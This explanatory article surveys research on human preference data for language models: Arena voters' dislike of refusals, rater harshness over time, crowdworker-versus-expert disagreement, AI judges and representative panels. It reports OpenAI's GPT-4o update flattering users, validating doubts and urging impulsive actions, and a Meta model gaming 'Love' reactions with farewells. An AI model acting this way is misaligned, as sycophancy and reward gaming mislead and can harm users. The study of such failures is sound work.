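Arena voters clearly differ from paid raters in what they like. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding such differences without deciding in advance what to look for. The method converts each answer in a comparison into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks this difference down into a few of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature from examples, in words such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

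On Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content, which voters overwhelmingly chose. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

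Preferences for humour and informality also differ between datasets. In data from Reddit, a witty one-liner in place of advice raised a response's chance of winning by 3 points, and slang or informal language raised it by 7. Arena voters also liked flippant jokes, but Anthropic's raters disliked them. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, a dislike of an informal tone was the largest effect among the features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets.

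These contrasts also reflect differences in the prompts, the models that answered them and the instructions raters received. Anthropic's red-teaming raters picked the more harmful reply, while Arena asks visitors which answer is better. The same person might therefore vote for a harmful answer on Arena and mark it as harmful for Anthropic.

Movva and colleagues then tested how Arena voters' dislike of refusals affects a reward model. They trained one on Arena votes, and it picked the safe answer 8.9 percent of the time on a standard test where random guessing would score 25 percent. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, it scored 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on other skills such as mathematics.

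Reversing a vote goes further than reducing its weight, because it makes the vote count for the opposite answer. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer in these comparisons, so giving each person equal weight would probably not have solved the problem. The researchers in effect replaced the voters' judgement with their own. Few people would object to this when the request is for help with a crime, but the same technique could override voters whose preferences are reasonable.

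The reversed votes also changed the leaderboard. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 66 percent.

### Voters who become harder to please

The same voter may also judge differently from one year to the next. Chen and colleagues tested this with models that never changed, such as dated versions that companies promise not to alter. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so the models' reputations could not explain any harsher verdicts on the same pair over time.

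From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters judged fourteen pairs often in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. The models on the site also improved over this period. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against an average one from May 2023. But across all votes, including those on newer models, the "both are bad" share rose only from 19.4 to 20.6 percent.

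New voters with higher standards explain only part of this rise. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, verdicts from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Heavy voters were not responsible for the trend, which was still 1.65 points a month without the busiest 1 percent. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts made little difference.

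However, the log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical prompts. They also could not tell whether voters demanded better answers or just read them more closely and noticed more mistakes.

Choices between two answers were more stable than judgements that an answer was unacceptable. Among votes that picked one of the two answers, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, the year with most of the votes. A choice made that January therefore means much the same as one made in August. The meaning of an "unacceptable" judgement did change, which is a problem for developers who combine these judgements from different periods. A heavy rater from 2023 and one from 2024 may have applied different standards to the same answer.

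Chen and colleagues partly corrected for voters becoming harsher. For each model, they estimated this change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that amount from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. For the eighteen models with enough votes, this reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### ChatGPT's thumbs and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which rates one answer without comparing it to another. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that used these ratings in a new way. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to roll it back three days later.

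OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more technical. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

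Suppose, for example, that the total reward is the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, and that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on thumbs. The frank answer has the higher total when w is below 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the frank answer 88 percent of the time when w is 0.4 and 12 percent of the time when w is 0.6. The example uses invented numbers because OpenAI did not publish its weights, but it shows that a modest change in weighting can reverse a model's behaviour.

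OpenAI does not blame the sycophancy on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company thinks each change may have contributed. It found that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in such a test too, much as Anthropic's two reward models both reflected the tastes of the same heavy raters. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with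 the release.

Afterwards, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good, and to change how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It also planned an optional early test for users who wanted to give feedback, who would be another self-selected group.

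Demand for a friendly manner persisted. Caoui (2025) notes in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because users still preferred GPT-4o's style. OpenAI later described GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default". A warm model need not be sycophantic, but these decisions suggest that users' tastes continued to influence the product.

Meta has had similar trouble with users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained to attract "Love" reactions. When Meta gave this goal a large weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, because affectionate farewells had often earned such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, offers an explanation: people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. They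 also often leave useful clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give long answers and ask fewer questions. Meta decided to use these ratings only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct goal in reinforcement learning.

### Whether frequent users drove the change

Someone who uses a chatbot more has more chances to rate it. A person who reads 1,000 replies a month and rates 2 percent supplies 20 ratings, while a person who reads 50 and rates the same fraction supplies one. Frequent users may rate a smaller fraction of replies, which would shrink the difference. People who enjoy a model's manner also have more reason to keep using it, so their tastes could count for more over time.

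Written feedback also becomes more common as conversations get longer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public datasets and found that over half of users' later messages contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Most of it was negative, but in reading examples of praise, they noticed that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, which resembles the Arena voters' dislike of refusals. Thumbs ratings may follow a different pattern from these typed messages.

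Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode shows that frequent raters caused it. The company didn't break down the ratings by how often people gave them, and it didn't blame heavy raters. Its explanation would work just as well if millions of people each rated once or twice and slightly preferred agreeable answers. In that case, giving each person equal weight would have produced the same model. OpenAI could test whether heavy raters made a difference by training one reward model with equal weight per rating and another with equal weight per user, then comparing how they score flattering answers.

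Concentrated influence is still a risk, since researchers have found that a single user's feedback can alter a model for everyone.

### Filtering users by estimated reliability

A company can't easily check whether millions of users rate carefully, because each one asks different questions and nobody knows the right answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating each user's reliability from that user's own choices. Their method shows people two answers from different models, one of them stronger. Let μ be the share of cases in which careful users prefer the stronger model's answer, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Then

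P(the user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 74 percent, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 74 percent of the time, while a user who clicks at random picks it 50 percent of the time. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating each user's attentiveness. The company can then discard ratings from the least attentive users.

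Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each rated 50 pairs of answers, with a reward model standing in for a careful person's judgement. They used DPO to tune a model separately on everyone's ratings, on the ratings left after filtering, and on ratings filtered by the users' true attentiveness, which a real company would not know. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the original.

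| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was clearly stronger but had no effect when the same model wrote both answers, because careful and careless users' choices then followed the same pattern.

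The method might also increase the influence of heavy raters. Cai and Li suggest keeping a user only if there is, for example, a 95 percent chance that their attentiveness exceeds a set level. Suppose half of all users are fully attentive, the other half click at random, and μ is 74 percent. A user who picks the stronger model's answer four times out of four has an 83 percent chance of being attentive, so the company would discard their ratings. It would keep the ratings of a user who picks that answer 37 times out of 50, because their chance of being attentive is over 99 percent. The experiments could not reveal this effect because every simulated user gave 50 ratings.

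A careful user with unusual tastes could also look careless. If someone likes the weaker model's gentle tone enough to choose its answers half the time, the formula gives that person an attentiveness of zero. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone, which rules out such a person. They suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account where this assumption fails. Grouping would protect people with unusual tastes only if the company could identify them, which takes many ratings from each person.

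## When crowdworkers and experts judge the same answers

A developer can hire raters it trusts more, such as experts, instead of hiring crowdworkers and filtering them afterwards. That choice gives experts all the weight and crowdworkers none. To find out whether it matters, researchers need both groups to judge the same answers, and few public datasets allow this comparison. PRISM has one rater per conversation. Nvidia originally released HelpSteer2 with averaged scores and no record of who gave them.

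MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts on a five-point scale. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the 189 people who made these judgements came from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and that they counted as experts because of their level of education, not because they specialised in assessing chatbots. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 227 people in the same data. Both counts imply an average of roughly 200 judgements per person.

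### How often the two groups differ

In *Whose Gold?*, the independent researcher Anik Jha reduced each group's ratings to one label per comparison (A, B or tie). With two people in each group, this often meant choosing one label for two conflicting ratings. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of comparisons, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a group would not vary.

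Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups' labels differed on 23.6 percent of these (about 680). The groups picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the 2,885 (about 265). In the other disagreements, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

On the full dataset, the result depends heavily on the rule for counting splits. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means a split between A and B counts as A, and a split between B and a tie counts as B.

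| Rule for a split within a group | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Jha attributes the changed ranking in the last row to a quirk of the data, in which B won 1.78 times as often as A. The mirror-image rule does not change the ranking. Jha also considers 9.2 percent a minimum, because these comparisons are easier to agree on than the rest, but counting every split as a tie gives a lower figure.

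A second dataset gave similar results. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its creators judged some of the same answers as the experts they had recruited. On 246 comparisons without splits, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5 percent and chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent (21 comparisons). Their labels again ranked six models in the same order. Neither group consisted of crowdworkers, so such differences are not unique to them.

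### How much of the difference is chance

Some reversals would occur even if crowdworkers and experts had identical preferences. Suppose that each comparison has one answer that people in both groups tend to prefer, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Among comparisons without splits, the two groups then pick opposite winners in this share of cases:

2q²(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)²

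If crowdworkers and experts shared the same preferences, and raters in both groups departed from them about 18 percent of the time (q ≈ 0.82), the share of reversals would be 9.2 percent, which would account for all of Jha's reversals.

One person's choices may well vary this much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6 percent if slightly better. Ignoring ties, someone who picks their usual favourite about 85 percent of the time would repeat a choice at the higher rate. The sample is tiny, and the answers came from a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, so the rates may not apply to MultiPref.

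A useful control would be to split the raters into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and compare the pairs' labels. If these mixed pairs reversed each other as often as the original groups did, expertise would explain none of the reversals. Jha does not report this comparison.

The models' overall win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so by a rough calculation, random variation between raters alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two groups probably have somewhat different preferences, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the number of reversals.

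### Why the ranking of six models did not move

Most of the differences between crowdworkers and experts cancel out in a ranking, because each model gains some wins and loses others. Two neighbouring models trade places only if the difference between the shifts in their win rates is larger than the gap between those win rates. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps in the MultiPref ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's estimate, the two closest models had a 38 percent chance of swapping, but they kept their order.

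Adding models makes the gaps between them smaller. The six models span about 20 points, so ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, each neighbouring pair has about a 20 percent chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is 1 − 0.80⁹, or about 0.86. With twenty models, that chance is 0.9997.

Jha checked this method against a simulation that resampled the real comparisons and displaced at least one model 28 percent of the time. The formula gives the same figure for six evenly spaced models, but the match looks like a coincidence because the real models are not evenly spaced. One pair alone had a 38 percent chance of swapping, so the formula's figure for the real ranking must be at least 38 percent. The figure of 0.86 is therefore only a rough estimate, though crowded rankings are clearly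 more fragile. A swap between two models 2 points apart would matter little to most people choosing a chatbot.

### What a reward model could learn from each group

Even when crowdworkers and experts rank language models the same way, reward models trained on their choices may differ, because a reward model learns what kinds of answers people prefer. Suppose one language model always writes short answers and another always writes long ones. For technical questions, experts prefer the short answers and crowdworkers prefer the long ones. For casual questions, each group's preference is reversed. If both kinds of question are equally common, the two models tie in both groups' rankings. Yet a reward model trained on the experts' choices would learn the opposite preferences from one trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

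Jha conjectures that reward models inherit such differences but did not train any. For that to happen, the reversals must follow a pattern, because a reward model will largely average out random slips. Researchers could use MultiPref to test the conjecture by training one reward model on each group's labels and comparing the two models' scores for new answers. They would also need to train two reward models on labels from mixed groups to show how much the scores differ by chance.

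### Whether AI judges side with the crowd

Developers often defend an AI judge, a language model that rates answers in place of people, by reporting how often it agrees with humans. Jha gave 2,500 MultiPref comparisons to three judges that anyone can download, showing each pair of answers in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

| AI judge | Agreement with crowdworkers | Agreement with experts | Verdicts that reverse when the answers swap places |
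|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Over all comparisons, the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three no longer clearly differ from zero. Other choices mattered more than the choice of human raters. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, the judge repeated its own verdict on 47.2 percent of comparisons.

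Jha first suspected that noise in the labels made the judges lean toward the crowdworkers' preferences. If so, the most consistent judge should have leaned most, but it leaned least. Another possible cause is that developers tuned these judges mainly on crowdworkers' ratings. Jha could not test this without knowing what data the judges were trained on.

On news summaries, an AI judge's scores matched experts' ratings much better than crowdworkers'. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Across six sizes of the same model, larger judges generally tracked the experts more closely, but none tracked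 the crowdworkers. AI judges therefore have no general tendency to agree with crowdworkers over experts, and a claim that a judge agrees with humans means little unless it specifies which humans.

### Why raters disagree

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five problems: raters who do not follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items that lack necessary information, questions that depend on personal values, and raters from the wrong population. Retraining helps when raters do not follow the instructions, but it does not fix vague instructions or missing information.

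Unclear instructions can mislead AI judges as well as people. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges that agreed moderately with SummEval's experts on three qualities but disagreed with them systematically on fluency. The researchers had asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case, which may have lowered the judges' scores.

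Missing information also makes raters disagree. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), people labelled how two passages of text relate to each other, with only a sentence or two of context on either side. Some disagreed because they imagined different surrounding text. The study attributes 31 percent of differences to ambiguity in the text and 11 percent to error. Raters face the same difficulty when a chatbot prompt leaves out what the user wants.

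*Diverging Preferences* provides the best evidence on MultiPref itself. Raters picked different winners in about 39 percent of MultiPref's comparisons, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and looked for reasons in the text, sometimes finding more than one. Length played a part in 38 percent of the sample, formatting in 20 percent, an underspecified prompt in 20 percent, refusals on safety grounds in 16 percent, and errors in the answers in 14 percent.

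Differences in stylistic taste seem to explain more of the disagreement than factual mistakes do. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons without asking the raters, and when three of the researchers coded the same examples, they agreed only moderately about the causes. A rater who prefers short answers can also apply that preference carelessly.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offers some evidence against carelessness as the main cause of disagreement. The researchers used mouse tracking to follow what raters read, and found no link between skipping more of an answer and disagreeing more with other raters. Retesting the same people would test this more directly, but it is rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers report doing so.

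Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions where people disagree because of their values. This makes sense if a project has a definite concept to measure. In preference data, clearer instructions also shift influence from the raters to whoever writes them, as happened with InstructGPT.

### Inconsistent raters and harm labels

Some ratings may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) found a person in PRISM who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They then studied *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US-based raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

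To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then took each rater's scores on each theme with at least five ratings and computed

inconsistency = variance of the scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Each random set contains as many scores as the theme it is compared with. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores on one theme vary as much as their scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by the rater's own variance keeps raters from looking inconsistent just because they use the whole scale. Most raters had average ratios below 1. Their demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

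The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 prompts that flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 that flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6 percent includes both, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the label for only about 11 percent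 of prompts.

However, a reliable rater can also have a high ratio. Someone might give a low score to a question about how a school records grades and a high score to a request for pupils' personal details. Both questions concern privacy, but the wide gap between the scores may reflect a careful distinction. Someone who finds everything about privacy alarming would look more consistent. Filtering out raters with high ratios could therefore remove thoughtful people, and in this dataset it would favour stricter raters.

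Pairs of prompts with the same meaning provide a cleaner test of a rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three such pairs, and the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. No one has tested whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

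Reweighting, however, made little difference to the same paper's 44 cases from PRISM, in which one rater scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. Counting each rater equally, rather than each case, changed the average gap by less than one point for every type of inconsistency and lowered it from 35.0 to 33.2 overall, so raters with several cases were about as erratic as the others. In PluriHarms, by contrast, more inconsistent raters tended to give lower average harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65.

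### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Developers may hope that disagreement averages out if they hire enough raters. This works for independent errors. Suppose that a group's scores lean away from the public's by b points, and that each rater adds an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n raters from this group then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

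With b = 5 and σ = 20 on a 100-point scale, one rater is typically off by 21 points, the average of 16 raters by 7 and the average of 1,600 by 5. Hiring more people from the same group cannot bring the typical error below 5 points.

Raters could lean the same way because of their background, training or working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that distressing work makes raters favour emotionally validating answers, though they have not measured this. In one of their illustrations, raters make 20 percent of comparisons under such conditions, which raise the chance of picking a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of comparisons won by that kind of answer rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, regardless of the number of raters. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, the share becomes 53 percent.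 RLHF with β = 0.1, starting from a model that gives both kinds of answer equally often, would then produce a model that gives the favoured kind 77 percent of the time.

Shared conditions also make a large pool less informative than it looks. In another illustration, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who work in clusters of 200 and make one judgement each. If judgements within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the pool gives about the same precision as 48 independent raters, even though everyone contributes equally. AI judges can have the same problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges matched people's choice of A, B or tie about half the time. Five of the judges agreed more with one another than with the other three.

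SummEval shows that members of a group can agree with each other and still disagree with another group. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd's ratings were not random. Yet the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at no more than 0.07 on any of the four qualities. Narayanan found that the crowd's scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, whereas the experts' scores differed clearly between systems. Adding crowdworkers would give a more precise measure of the crowd's opinion but would not bring it closer to the experts'.

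The procedure may have contributed to this gap, because the experts saw one another's scores before rating a second time, while the crowdworkers rated only once. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right. Combining their scores would not settle which was right, because the result would depend on how many people the developer had hired from each group.

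## Changing who rates: models trained on different groups and on a representative panel

Training a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings shows directly whether the groups' disagreements change what the model does. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study of whose views models hold, compared models' opinions with those of 60 US demographic groups. But a finished model has also learned from web text and example answers, so its opinions alone don't show what the raters contributed.

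### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. Everyone gave the same number of the 27,375 ratings, so there were no heavy raters. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings about 85 percent of the time.

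Some of this disagreement was between groups of raters. The paper reports that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The regression tables in its extended version show that this is a difference in odds, not in average scores. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, about 45 percent of otherwise similar men would. American and German raters did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

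Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open models with DPO, each time on one group's ratings. When comparing two groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and labeled their emotional awareness as yes or no.

| Groups | Quality | Odds ratio in the ratings | Share of the first group that agrees when half of the second does | Difference between the tuned models |
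|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% | 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% | 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings |

In the last two rows, Black raters and conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower for it. This can happen because DPO learns only from which of two answers was rated higher, so a group's generosity to every answer has no effect on the model. The model's score depends on which answers the group preferred and how GPT-4o-mini scores the resulting style. The higher scores for the models tuned on liberal and White raters may only mean that those raters judge emotional awareness more like GPT-4o-mini does. Two human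 experts agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time on 50 answers, which shows that the scores are sensible but not whose idea of emotional awareness they reflect.

The three differences are also less certain than their statistical significance across the seven models suggests, because all seven models learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity uses at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group, and another 138 people might have produced a different gap. Splitting the participants at random and training a model on each half would show how large a gap arises by chance, but the paper's four experiments don't include this control.

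Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the six groups. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore helps fairly little in predicting how that person will rate a particular answer.

### Design choices that moved the models further

The same study varied how training used the ratings, which allows a comparison on one scale. Each row below gives the difference in toxicity between two ways of tuning the same seven models.

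| Change | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's rating | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ratings only | 0.203 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt and favours those above their average score. Ali and colleagues compared it with DPO on combined data for toxicity and emotional awareness. The other rows use only toxicity ratings.

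Who rated mattered less than any of these technical choices, partly because some of the choices also changed the amount of data. The two-point scale discards neutral ratings, and requiring unanimity discards about 85 percent of the answers. The amount of data is a weaker explanation for why keeping every rating worked better than majority voting. Averaging also leaves one label per answer, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.242 for keeping every rating and 0.158 for majority voting. If one person in three finds an answer vile, that rating still affects the average but is lost in a majority vote.

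The comparison by gender is also more extreme than any correction a developer would make, because it replaces a pool of men with a pool of women. If the effect is proportional to women's share of the pool, raising that share from 30 to 50 percent would lower toxicity by only 0.007. The effect might be larger for questions on which the sexes, or any other groups, disagree more sharply than they did about these answers.

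### Location bias after tuning

American and German raters gave similar ratings, but both countries are rich and Western. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) covers a wider range of countries. It compares models' answers to 245 survey questions, before and after tuning, with those of representative samples in seven countries. Before tuning, Meta's open model Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians. For the tuned chat version, the gap was 4.5 points. The untuned model agreed with Americans 1.4 points more than with Chinese respondents, and the tuned version 3.1 points more. The untuned model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the tuned version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly. The other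 models showed similar trends.

The study can't show that American raters caused the shift. Three of the four chat models got their preference data from GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat learned from human raters, but Meta never released the version from just before preference tuning, so the shift could have come from the example answers the model learned to imitate.

Ryan and colleagues also found a reward model whose bias did not carry over to the language model tuned with it. They asked the reward model behind Starling, another open model, to score country names as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4 percent of other countries, and its ranking closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet Starling ranked countries much as related untuned models did, probably because such questions hardly came up in preference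 tuning. A skewed rater pool can therefore distort a reward model without changing the language model on topics that the training prompts don't cover.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, start from this location bias and look for its source in reward models. They measured how often nine reward models preferred the same answer as people in PRISM. Agreement differed by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points between the best- and worst-matched locations, depending on the reward model. The gap was 7.8 to 16.1 points between religions and 0.8 to 5.6 between genders.

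These gaps overstate the real differences, because the gap between the highest and lowest of many groups can be large by chance alone. If ten groups had identical true agreement and each figure had a typical sampling error of 2 points, the expected gap would be about 6 points. Some of PRISM's religious groups are very small, so their figures have larger sampling errors. People in PRISM also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may match one region's preferences less well because people there asked harder questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern by location reflects where labelling companies hire, but they had no records of who rated the reward models' training data.

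### How PRISM keeps any one person from dominating

PRISM does record who rated what. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. They matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas so that countries with many active Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. The participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

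Each participant filled in a survey and was then asked to hold six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

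The limit of six conversations rules out heavy raters. Four answers to an opening message yield at most six comparisons, and each later turn yields one. With conversations of at most ten turns, a participant who followed the instructions could supply no more than 90 comparisons, and the average participant supplied about 41. Even if the comparisons were divided as unevenly as that limit allows, the effective number of raters would be above 600, far more than in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

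Preferences in PRISM varied with the person, the place and the subject. One version of the open model Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one version of Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia. Another open model, Zephyr, did well on controversial subjects and badly in unguided conversations. Some of these differences may be noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often differed from one another on which of the top ten models was best.

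They also tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a group from the US sample, identified the group's favourite model, and checked how the whole population had rated it. Groups of 10 or 20 chose worse models than groups of 100. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole, but worse ones for everybody who wasn't White.

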